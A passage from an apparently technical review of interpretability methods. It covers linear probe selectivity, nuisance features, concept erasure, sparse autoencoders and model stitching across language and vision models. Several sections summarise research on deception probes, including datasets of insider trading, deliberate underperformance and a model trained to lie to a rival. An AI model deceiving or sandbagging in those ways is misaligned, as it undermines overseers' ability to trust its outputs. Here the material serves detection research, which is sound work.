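
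Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both tasks.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) complicates the claim that only the probe itself can learn the control task. It found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Low selectivity could therefore mean that a layer identifies words clearly, which would not be a fault. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too easy and unlike real language, where a word such as "run" can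 be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that has to memorise its labels needs more bits, so this measure penalises memorising without tuning the probe against a control.

Random labels show how much a probe can memorise only when the same items appear in training and testing. For example, a researcher might have ten photographs of each object and give each object a random label. The probe can use the labels it memorised if the test photographs show the same objects. With new objects, its accuracy on the random labels will be at chance, so selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus chance. For most concepts, holding out whole objects, words or topics is easier than building a control task.

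A probe can have high selectivity even if it detects only something correlated with the target property. If harmful requests in the data tend to contain alarming words, for example, a probe can detect those words in requests outside its training data without memorising anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the target property.

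### Probes that read a nuisance feature

Suppose alarming words appear in 90% of the harmful requests and are absent from 90% of the harmless ones. A probe that detects only those words is 90% accurate. On balanced data, where half of each group contains alarming words, its accuracy falls to 50%. If only 10% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones contain them, its accuracy falls to 10%. A researcher who tested only on data like the training set would not see either drop.

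*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that a probe can perfectly separate examples with a concept from those without it and still respond to a nuisance feature. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and define N the same way for the nuisance feature. Suppose one probe's score is T and another's is T + 0.8N. The second probe gives every example with the concept a score of at least 1 and every example without it a score of at most 0.8. Both probes therefore rank all examples with the concept above all those without it, so both have a perfect AUROC of 1 (guessing gives 0.5). But an edit that changes only N moves the second probe's score by 0.8, almost as much as the change of 1 from an edit that changes only T.

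Klein tested for such shifts in two language models. Klein trained the probes on samples in which the nuisance feature matched the concept 90% of the time, then ran them on pairs of texts that were meant to differ only in the nuisance. For restaurant reviews, people had rewritten the comments about the food and left those about the service alone. A language model made the other edits, swapping the gendered words and first names in biographies of surgeons and nurses, and adding or removing either negations or first-person words in product reviews.

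Two language models judged each pair, and the main results use only the edits that both accepted. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to see how much the scores moved when neither property changed. The table gives the average shift as a fraction of the gap between the two classes. Each range covers only the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

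| Concept | Nuisance | Shift, Qwen2.5-7B | Shift, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Good or bad food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | First-person words | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

The typical placebo shift was between 0.01 and 0.06. In Qwen, changing a reviewer's opinion of the food moved every one of these "service" scores more than halfway to the opposite verdict. For surgeons and nurses, equally accurate probes differed more than fourfold in how much they relied on gender. Accuracy did not reliably predict which probes had smaller shifts, since its rank correlation with the shift ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

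The probes' training data caused most of the problem. In ordinary product reviews, first-person words are about as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. When Klein's training samples linked first-person words to negative reviews, the probes relied on them more than on negation, which really is more common in negative reviews. With balanced samples, the average shift mostly disappeared, except for food and service, where it still reached 0.28 in Qwen. The directions for food and service were already close together in the models, so a probe for one partly detected the other.

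When researchers can't balance their data, they can choose probes by how well they do on examples where the concept and the nuisance point to different labels. Klein did this and also removed the nuisance directions from the activations before fitting the probes. For surgeons and nurses in Qwen, the shift fell from 0.22 to 0.03, and AUROC dropped by only 0.002.

The edits are the weak point of this evidence. One of the two judges also wrote the machine edits, the judges often disagreed, and two other language models labeled 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as faulty. The food and service result is less vulnerable to these problems because people wrote those edits. Klein's method also works only for a nuisance that somebody has named.

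For *toxic*, a concept closer to AI safety concerns, the judges rejected most of the edits, but the probes' scores on unedited comments were enough to show a problem. Klein trained probes on data in which toxic comments usually mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people and non-toxic comments usually did not. The most accurate of these probes tended to score harmless comments that mentioned those groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

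### Probes on new domains

Testing a probe on data from a different source can reveal a nuisance variable that nobody thought of. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for truth failed even on negated statements, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

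Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes that detect harmful requests. On the first test set, whose safe requests deliberately include alarming words, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only the text. On a second set, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but were benign. The comparison with a text-only classifier is worth copying, because a probe that does no better provides little evidence about the model.

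Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, ran a larger test on how well someone writes in a foreign language, a concept with no sharp boundaries. They used essays from nine collections in seven languages, seven language models and five types of probe, including nonlinear ones. They measured agreement between the probes' predictions and human ratings by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones. Agreement averaged 0.587 when the training and test essays came from the same mixture of collections, and 0.379 when the test essays came from a collection left out of the training data.

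A simple predictor that used only essay length, sentence length and word length also did worse on new collections, but the probes' advantage over it fell from 0.141 to 0.043. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of particular collections, such as topic and language, instead of proficiency in general. That probably explains much of the drop, but the labels may explain some of it. In one collection, an essay's level is the level of the course the learner attended, and in another it comes from judges who ranked pairs of essays. If an intermediate learner in one collection would count as advanced in another, even a perfect probe for proficiency would lose accuracy.

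A new domain can also be too easy a test. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe trained on questions about one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. All three used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise it. A more convincing test changes something the suspected shortcut depends on. In *H-Probes* (2026), probes trained to read the structure of trees with one or two levels still worked on trees with three or four, where a probe that had memorised particular shallow trees would have failed.

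### Erasing or shifting the concept

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers edit the activations partway through the network, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the output changes. They can erase a concept direction w by removing each activation vector's component along it:

x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

Every stimulus then gets the same score from the probe. Alternatively, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αw, which pushes the activations towards the concept or, if α is negative, away from it.

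Erasing a direction may not remove all the information. If a researcher erases (6, 0.5) from model A, one dimension remains, with dog at 0, wolf at 1.99, car at −0.50 and truck at 2.49. The animals and the vehicles now have the same average, so logistic regression can't use this dimension to separate them. But the animals lie in the middle and the vehicles at the two ends, so a nonlinear probe could still classify all four, and so could the later layers of a real network. If behaviour doesn't change after an erasure, the model may still be using the remaining information.

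In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to find out which grammatical properties the language model BERT relies on to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

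| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after erasure | Words predicted after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could find the start of a phrase quite well, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers than the one they edited. Erasing part of speech hurt prediction far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech.

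The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. The procedure removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and found that random removal did more damage than targeted erasure in two of them. They then tried a method that removes only one direction per class, based on the class averages. Erasing grammatical relations this way removed 41 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. So BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but the original method did too much damage to show it.

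An ideal edit would change the concept completely and leave everything else unchanged. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both with separately trained probes. They edited whether BERT represented the subject of a sentence as singular or plural and checked whether the representation of another noun changed too. Erasing the property scored about 0.3 for completeness, where 1 is ideal, while shifting it to the opposite value along the same probe's directions scored 1.00. The two approaches scored similarly for keeping the other noun's representation unchanged, at 0.78 and 0.72. No method worked well in every layer.

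Canby and colleagues suggest an explanation for the gap. The subject of an English sentence must be singular or plural, so erasing number produces activations that correspond to no possible sentence. Their checking probes were not trained on such activations, so the low scores may partly reflect probe errors rather than failed erasure. The model's later layers may also respond unreliably to these activations, so changing the concept to another value that really occurs is usually the better test.

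### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a human label for every concept it looks for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without any labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time:

x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ is how active it is for this input. Each pair is called a feature. A researcher interprets a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, as with the dimensions of a SPoSE embedding. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find, so its features could in principle be evidence of the model's own ontology.

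In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes and SAEs can isolate four known concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) in two small language models. They generated sentences that varied in these concepts and controlled how strongly two of them were correlated in the training data. Probes identified the concepts considerably better than SAEs did, until the correlation reached about 0.9. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was usually spread over about ten features.

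Mueller and colleagues then steered the SAE feature most closely associated with each concept and used probes on the models' final layer to measure what changed. If features isolate concepts, turning up the feature for past tense should change tense but not sentiment. In practice, many unrelated concepts changed too. The researchers divided the effect on the target by the total effect on all values of the other three concepts. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of SAE. At a ratio of 0.29, the side effects added up to more than three times the intended effect. They were spread over seven to nine values, so the average side effect was a little under half as large as the intended one.

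The researchers steered each feature by setting it to five times its highest normal activation, and a smaller increase might have caused fewer side effects. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects did not come from interference between features. Evidently, a feature that detects one concept can influence several.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to analyze a successful truth probe. They told a language model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked the SAE's features in two ways, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 features on each list had only 22 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how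 many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it.

Some of this difference arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. It is also doubtful that these features represent a concept of truth. In one run, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the answers did not become more accurate. That looks more like a reduced tendency to answer "True" than a loss of information about which statements are true.

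*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper separation for toxicity between the features that affect a probe's score and those that affect the model's next word. In one model, removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score cut the score by more than half and never changed the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed it every time and barely affected the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness in that model, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases. But predicting one word is a narrow test, because a model may not use the information that a quotation is toxic until several sentences later, when it could repeat the quotation.

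### What a failed probe shows

A probe may fail on a new domain because it learned the wrong direction, not because the model lacks a general concept. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about deliberately poor performance. Its AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on the new datasets themselves scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the model's representations contained the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports the same pattern for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct.

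Success on each dataset separately doesn't prove that one concept underlies them all, because each probe could be detecting a different cue. Yoo and Skapars therefore restricted the role-playing probe to between 8 and 15 principal components of the activations, which brought its performance close to that of the probes trained on the new data. This suggests that a shared direction exists. However, they chose the components using labelled examples from the new datasets, so someone with only the role-playing data could not have found them this way. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to encode, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one dataset but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on another.

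A score far below chance is even weaker evidence that information is missing. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to tell an ally a secret value truthfully and to lie about it to a rival. A truth probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, meaning it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. With the ally, the true value was always the answer the model was supposed to give, so the training data could not determine which of the two the probe would read. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

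Failure on familiar data is harder to explain away, but it still has several possible causes. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token, used too few examples, or relied on labels that people themselves don't agree on. The model may also represent the concept in a form that the probe cannot detect. For example, if model A's later layers responded to dog and truck but not to wolf and car, they would be using a distinction that no linear probe of this layer could find. Elazar and colleagues' claim that the model cannot be using the information if a probe's accuracy is no better than random is therefore too strong for linear probes.

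The evidence that a model lacks a concept is stronger if nonlinear probes also fail in every layer, with varied training data, while the same procedure finds other concepts of similar difficulty. If the concept is missing, the model should also do badly on tasks that require it. If it can reliably tell agreement from refusal in new situations described in new words, it must carry that information somewhere, and the probe failed to detect it.

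## Testing interchangeability with model stitching

Model stitching tests whether a model's later layers can use information from another model's activations, whereas erasing a direction from a model's activations tests whether that model's own later layers use the information in that direction. A researcher runs the first part of one network (the sender), passes its activations through a simple map, and feeds the result into the last part of a second network (the receiver). If the combined network does as well as the receiver did alone, the two representations are interchangeable for that task.

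Model stitching cannot connect a network to a person, so it is relevant to human concepts only when human labels or judgments replace one of the two networks.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching and applied it to image networks in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak extended the method and argued that it reveals aspects of representations that CKA cannot. They also reported that networks produced by ordinary training can typically all be stitched to one another. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues stitched together image networks that had the same design but different initial random weights. A single affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant, matched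 the networks surprisingly well.

### Fitting the map

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze two trained models, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Choose layer i of the sender and layer j of the receiver.
3. Fit a map T, usually affine, from the sender's activations at layer i to the receiver's layer j.
4. Run new inputs through the combined network and divide its accuracy by the receiver's own.

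Write f_early for the sender's layers up to i, g_early for the receiver's layers up to j, and g_late for the receiver's remaining layers. The combined network computes g_late(T(f_early(x))). Researchers fit T in two main ways. Task training uses the correct answers y and minimises

Σ loss(g_late(T(f_early(x))), y)

Direct matching ignores the answers. It makes the mapped activations as close as possible to those the receiver would have produced for the same input, by minimising

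Σ ‖T(f_early(x)) − g_early(x)‖

Suppose the sender is the wheels detector from the four-item example, whose activation y is 0 for dog and wolf and 1 for car and truck. The receiver is model A, whose later layers output "vehicle" whenever unit 1 exceeds 3. Direct matching gives T(y) = (6y, 1 + 0.5y). This maps both animals to (0, 1) and both vehicles to (6, 1.5), which are the averages of model A's own activations, and all four answers are correct. Task training could arrive at T(y) = (600y, 0), which also gives correct answers, although model A never produces an activation near 600. Task training pushes activations towards such values because the usual loss keeps falling as the network grows more confident.

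### Putting human data on one side

The human embedding fitted to the THINGS choices can serve as the receiver's layer. A researcher would map a model's activations for each object onto the embedding's 66 dimensions, then use the SPoSE choice rule in place of the receiver's later layers. This is close to the linear map that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to human choices. If the stitched system predicted those choices well, that would likewise show that the model contains the information people use.

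Mapping in the opposite direction would be more informative. A researcher could fit a map on other objects, use it to convert the 66 human numbers for *kettle* into activations, substitute these for a language model's own activations for the word, and ask the model whether the object holds water. Correct answers would show that the distinctions people express in similarity judgments are enough for the model's later layers to treat the object as a kettle. Wrong answers would be harder to interpret, since 66 numbers may leave out too much about any one object.

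The receiver can also be a network trained on human labels, such as one that sorts photographs into categories people named. The labels tie its outputs to human usage, but its internal layers may still work in a way no person would recognise.

### Controls

The simplest check is to stitch a model to itself at the same layer. The map could leave everything unchanged, so the score should be perfect, and no other layer should score higher. A second check uses an untrained network as the sender. Random layers preserve much of the similarity present in the inputs, so if an untrained sender passes, either the task is too easy or the map itself is solving it.

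The researcher also has to stitch in both directions. An early layer can usually stand in for a later one, because the network itself computes the later layer from it, but the later layer may have discarded information that the early one still had. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if the receiver's later layers are ideal and the map can be as complex as necessary, perfect stitching is possible exactly when the sender's layer contains everything the receiver's layer has about the answer. That is a one-way relation, so they score a pair by its worse direction:

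S(A, B) = min(S(A → B), S(B → A))

They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks and found that the two directions often gave very different scores.

The result of a stitching test depends on the task as well as the direction. On the question "animal or vehicle?", the wheels detector and model A are interchangeable in both directions. But the detector sends dog and wolf to the same point, and if the task is to name all four items, the combined network can get at most two right. Almudévar and Ortega prove that a match on a detailed task guarantees a match on any coarser version of it, but not the reverse. They confirmed this with networks trained on 100 image classes that fall into 20 broader groups, where stitching scores were almost always at least as high for the groups as for the individual classes. Stitching models on a task with only a few possible answers therefore gives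 little evidence about finer concepts.

### Stitching noise into an image classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built pairs of networks known to rely on different information, then tested whether stitching would reveal the difference. Their first dataset showed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. They trained one network to recognise the digit regardless of colour, and another to recognise the colour regardless of digit. When they stitched the colour network into the digit network with a task-trained map, the combination performed better than the digit network alone at every layer tested.

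The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network that had seen only grey digits. They trained and tested the map on the plain patches, which contain no digits. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task.

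They then replaced the sending network's activations with clustered noise. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to make 6,000 samples of each. This also stitched successfully. With a network trained on ImageNet as the receiver, accuracy on the clustered noise was below 5% when it entered before the first or second block of layers, but 97% before the third and 100% after that. The receiver's own accuracy on photographs was 76%. In another test, an ImageNet network sent its activations for ten kinds of photograph into a network trained to recognise ten birds by their song. Stitching at the last layer gave 88% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78% on birdsong.

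An affine map can do this because, from a layer with D units, it can send up to D + 1 points to any targets, provided the points don't line up in some special way. Ten tight clusters in a layer of 512 units are little more than ten points, so the map can place each one wherever the receiver's later layers give the desired answer. The cluster for "red" doesn't need any connection with the digit it lands on. Smith and colleagues showed this by stitching a digit network to itself with the labels moved up by one, so that the correct answer for a picture of a 7 was "8". This worked too, especially in the later layers, although the network must represent 7 and 8 differently to tell them apart.

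Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues spread out the random clusters until they overlapped. A stitch trained on the task therefore mostly measures how well the sender separates the classes, which a linear probe measures with less effort.

Several of these experiments depart from normal practice because the map learns a task that the receiver was never trained on. The experiment with the colour and digit networks meets the usual conditions, but information about shape could have leaked through. Each design lacks the other's weakness, so together they make a good case that a successful task-trained stitch doesn't establish that two networks share information.

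A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues could not stitch a network trained on ImageNet photographs with altered textures into an ordinary ImageNet network. The best score was 49%, so on this measure random noise was a better match than a network trained on versions of the same pictures. They suggest that the altered-texture network separated its classes less well, or that training did not find a good map between the two networks.

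### Activations that no input produces

A result in *Model Stitching* (2023) had already raised doubts. Hernandez and colleagues found that late layers of one network could be stitched with high accuracy into much earlier layers of another, though early and late layers are supposed to serve different functions. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) argue that this happens because task training creates activations that the receiver would never produce by itself but that still lead to the right answer, like the value of 600 in the example.

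They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNets) and ten vision transformers to classify small photographs. For each layer, they tested which layer of the same network stitched best to it. The correct answer should be the layer itself. They then repeated the test that Kornblith and colleagues used for CKA, which was to find the corresponding layer in another network of the same design. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications.

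| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained stitch | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Directly matched stitch | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 8 |

For three-quarters of the transformer layers, a task-trained stitch rated some other layer as a better match for the layer than the layer itself.

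To test their explanation, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those from ordinary photographs. In most cases the detector separated activations produced by task-trained stitching from real ones almost perfectly, even though the combined network classified the images very well. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started from a map that changed nothing, so training had moved the map away from a perfect match to gain a little accuracy.

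Directly matched activations looked normal whenever accuracy was high, which is how a similarity measure should behave. However, direct matching did little better than guessing across transformers. This may also be a problem for language models, which are transformers, although all of the networks tested classified images.

### Testing what the sender ignores

Direct matching does not solve the shortcut problem. Suppose one network recognises cats by their shape and another by a coloured pixel added to every cat photograph. Both networks separate cats from dogs on those photographs, so an affine map fitted without using the correct labels can bring their activations close together. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found high scores for such a pair in the deeper layers with every fitting method they tried,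 including direct matching.

Their remedy uses inputs that the sender cannot tell apart:

1. Take a photograph x and record the sender's activations.
2. Start from an image of random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations nearly match those for x. Call the result x′.
3. Fit the map on images like x′, using the receiver's own response to x′ as the target.
4. Test the combined network on ordinary photographs.

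For the pixel network, x′ can be meaningless noise with the cat pixel in it. The receiver responds to it as noise, so the map learns to turn the sender's "cat" activations into the receiver's response to noise. The combined network therefore fails on real photographs. If the two networks ignored the same things, the receiver would respond to x′ much as it does to x, and the map would still work.

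With this change, the score between the pixel network and an ordinary one quickly fell to chance in deeper layers. Scores fell less for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted the map to the correct labels instead of the receiver's responses, the score stayed high, which suggests the altered images still contained the information the sender needed.

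The method is strict, perhaps too strict for some purposes, because two networks could agree on every photograph and still differ on synthetic noise. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no true measure of similarity to check against. But the method is useful for comparing models with people, because people can look at x and x′ and say whether they show the same thing. If a model treats a photograph of a cat and a patch of static as identical, a person can see that they differ without anyone comparing activations. Feather and colleagues, whom Athanasiadis and colleagues cite, compared biological and artificial networks this way and found that they ignore different things.

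### Plato's Key

Another remedy is to restrict the map. In *Plato's Key*, a November 2026 report from a Stanford research group, Cheng, Liu and colleagues allowed only a rotation and one scale factor. They tested whether one language model could use another's representation of a subject to recall a fact about it.

The receiver gets the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin". The researchers map the sender's activation vector at the word "France" and substitute it for the receiver's vector at "Germany", changing nothing else. If the receiver then answers "Paris", its later layers have used the sender's vector to look up a fact stored in the receiver's own weights.

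The map is

z_B = μ_B + s R(z_A − μ_A)

Here z_A is the sender's vector, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average vectors, and R is the rotation (possibly with a reflection) from Procrustes alignment. The scale s is the overall spread of the receiver's vectors divided by that of the sender's. The averages, rotation and scale are calculated directly, without feedback on whether the receiver gave the right answer.

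Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 language models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair they kept only facts that both models could recall unaided. They fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the two layers on a second set and measured success on a third. No subject appeared in more than one set, so if the test included France, no facts about France were used to fit the map.

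The median success rate across the pairs was 41%, with a range of 34% to 46%. The best control for each pair, such as a random rotation or one fitted to shuffled facts, succeeded 0.6% to 2.2% of the time. As an upper reference, the researchers swapped in the receiver's own vector for "France", which succeeded 55% of the time, so the sender's vector worked about three-quarters as often. Even the receiver's own vector fell well short of 100%, presumably because other parts of the network had already picked up "Germany" from earlier layers.

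That proportion ranged from 60% (Qwen2.5-14B sending to Qwen2.5-1.5B) to 93% (Llama-3.1-8B sending to Llama-3.2-3B). Models from the same family did not always match better. The five pairs within the Qwen family reached only 60% to 69%, less than most pairs from different families.

Two further results suggest that the models share a common arrangement. Rotating from A to B and then to C kept a median 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. Rotations between only the 256 largest principal components of each model kept 74% of the accuracy of a full rotation.

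### Why a rotation is harder to fool

A rotation with one scale factor preserves the shape of the sender's representations, so it cannot separate overlapping groups or change the size of one distinction relative to the others. In model A, the unit that separates dog from wolf carries 16% of the variation. An affine map could make that difference ten times as large if the receiver required a larger one. A rotation would leave its share at 16%, so a stitch that depends on this difference can succeed only if the receiver can use a difference of about that relative size.

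Restricting the map to rotations is not enough protection by itself. Ten clusters that are all equally far apart can be rotated onto ten others with the same spacing in any order, just as an equilateral triangle can be turned to put any corner at the top. Random vectors in a layer with many units are nearly equally far apart, so clustered noise might pass even this test if the receiver's classes were evenly spaced too. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions also has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, half as many as an unrestricted linear map.

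Testing the map on new subjects closes much of this gap. Because the map was not fitted on France, it could place France correctly only if France has roughly the same relation to the fitted subjects in both models. RSA tests for the same second-order match, but stitching also gives evidence that the receiver's later layers can use it.

More flexible maps did not do much better than the rotation. The table shows the number of pairs, out of 20, in which each alternative differed significantly from the rotation.

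| Map | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (a penalised linear map) | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Ridge regression, output rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with the scale that minimises squared error | 0 | 7 | 13 |

Maps fitted to minimise squared error, such as ridge regression, keep their outputs near the average, so the vectors they produce are too short. Rescaling the vectors to correct their length removed most of the linear map's disadvantage. The results therefore show that the additional freedom to stretch and skew adds little, not that a rotation is better than a linear map.

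*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models trained on different languages. After one model's vectors were rotated to align with the other's, the nearest vector in the other model was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, up from 0.2% with no map. An affine map and a neural network brought the vectors closer on average (errors of 0.44 and 0.46, against 0.69 for the rotation), but the nearest vector was the correct translation less often. Finding a translation is a weaker test than Cheng and colleagues' swap, because no later layer has to use the result.

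### What factual recall leaves untested

The swapped vector only has to identify a subject, and the receiver does the rest with its own weights. Countries, books and people have names that occur in similar contexts in almost any large collection of text, so it is unsurprising that the models arrange them alike. The experiment doesn't test whether a rotation could carry over *consent* or *harm*, which apply to situations and depend on who did what to whom. It also leaves out facts that either model failed to recall, and the models' representations may differ most on those facts.

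The fitting and test sets can share answers even when they share no subjects. If each set contains a different novel by the same author, the map may only need to get the author right, not the book. The layers were also chosen because they worked best, and at those layers the sender's vector for a subject may already contain part of the answer.

Cheng and colleagues also report that a sender's vector made the receiver produce 18% of a set of facts that it stored but could not recall by itself. EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato's Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026) puts the controls at 1.1% or less. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the receiver had stored these facts but represented the subject poorly. If the vector contained some of the answer, though, the sender may have supplied the fact. A random rotation would scramble the answer along with the subject, so it can't distinguish the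 two explanations.

The experiment does not support the conclusion in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) that networks "are converging on the same neurons" and that labs are paying to build nearly the same AI repeatedly. If individual neurons matched, reordering them would be enough to translate between the networks, but the experiment used a rotation, which generally mixes each of the sender's units into all of the receiver's. A 41% success rate at looking up facts about named subjects is also a poor measure of how much of two networks is the same.

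### Steering a classifier that learned from human labels

None of the 20 pairs includes human data. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, come closer. They used 19 vision transformers that were trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories and had never seen text. People chose the categories and labelled the photographs, so the output "elephant" is tied to what people call an elephant.

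Murphy and Brostow took one layer of a language model and calculated, for each word, the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for each category in the classifiers. They then fitted a rotation between the two sets of directions on about 585 category names and tested it on 120 others. They excluded close relatives of the test categories from the fitting. If the rotated direction for "elephant" is right, adding it to the classifier's activations should make the classifier favour its elephant category, whatever the photograph shows.

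Rotating the language models' directions into the classifiers raised the odds of the target category relative to the others in all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model, by about twentyfold on average. Shuffled rotations had almost no effect. Rotating the classifiers' directions into the language models worked about equally well. But measured in log-odds, the rotated directions had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own directions, and 20% of the effect of the language models' own directions. An unrestricted linear map did little better, at 27% and 23%.

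About two-thirds of the rise also appeared equally in closely related categories, so a direction for one breed of dog would raise other breeds almost as much. Once Murphy and Brostow set that shared part aside, the target category rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The language models and the classifiers therefore agree fairly well about broad categories but only slightly about finer ones.

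The human labels may account for part of the agreement. Vision models trained without labels matched language models in their activations but not in these directions, even after the researchers added a simple classifier on top. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models trained with labels learned the categories throughout the network, while the others learned them only in the added classifier. Labels also constrain what a classifier outputs more than how it gets there. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, so a direction that makes a classifier output "elephant" might represent grey, wrinkled skin.

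## From similar geometry to shared reference

Similarity scores also leave open what a representation refers to, and the four-item data show how much room there is for error. Suppose a researcher mixes up the rows of model A's matrix, exchanging dog with car and wolf with truck. The point that the model produces for a car now carries the label "dog". The six distances then rank as follows:

| Pair | Rank for people | Model A, right labels | Model A, exchanged labels |
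|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| car, truck | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| dog, car | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| wolf, truck | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| wolf, car | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| dog, truck | 6 | 6 | 5 |

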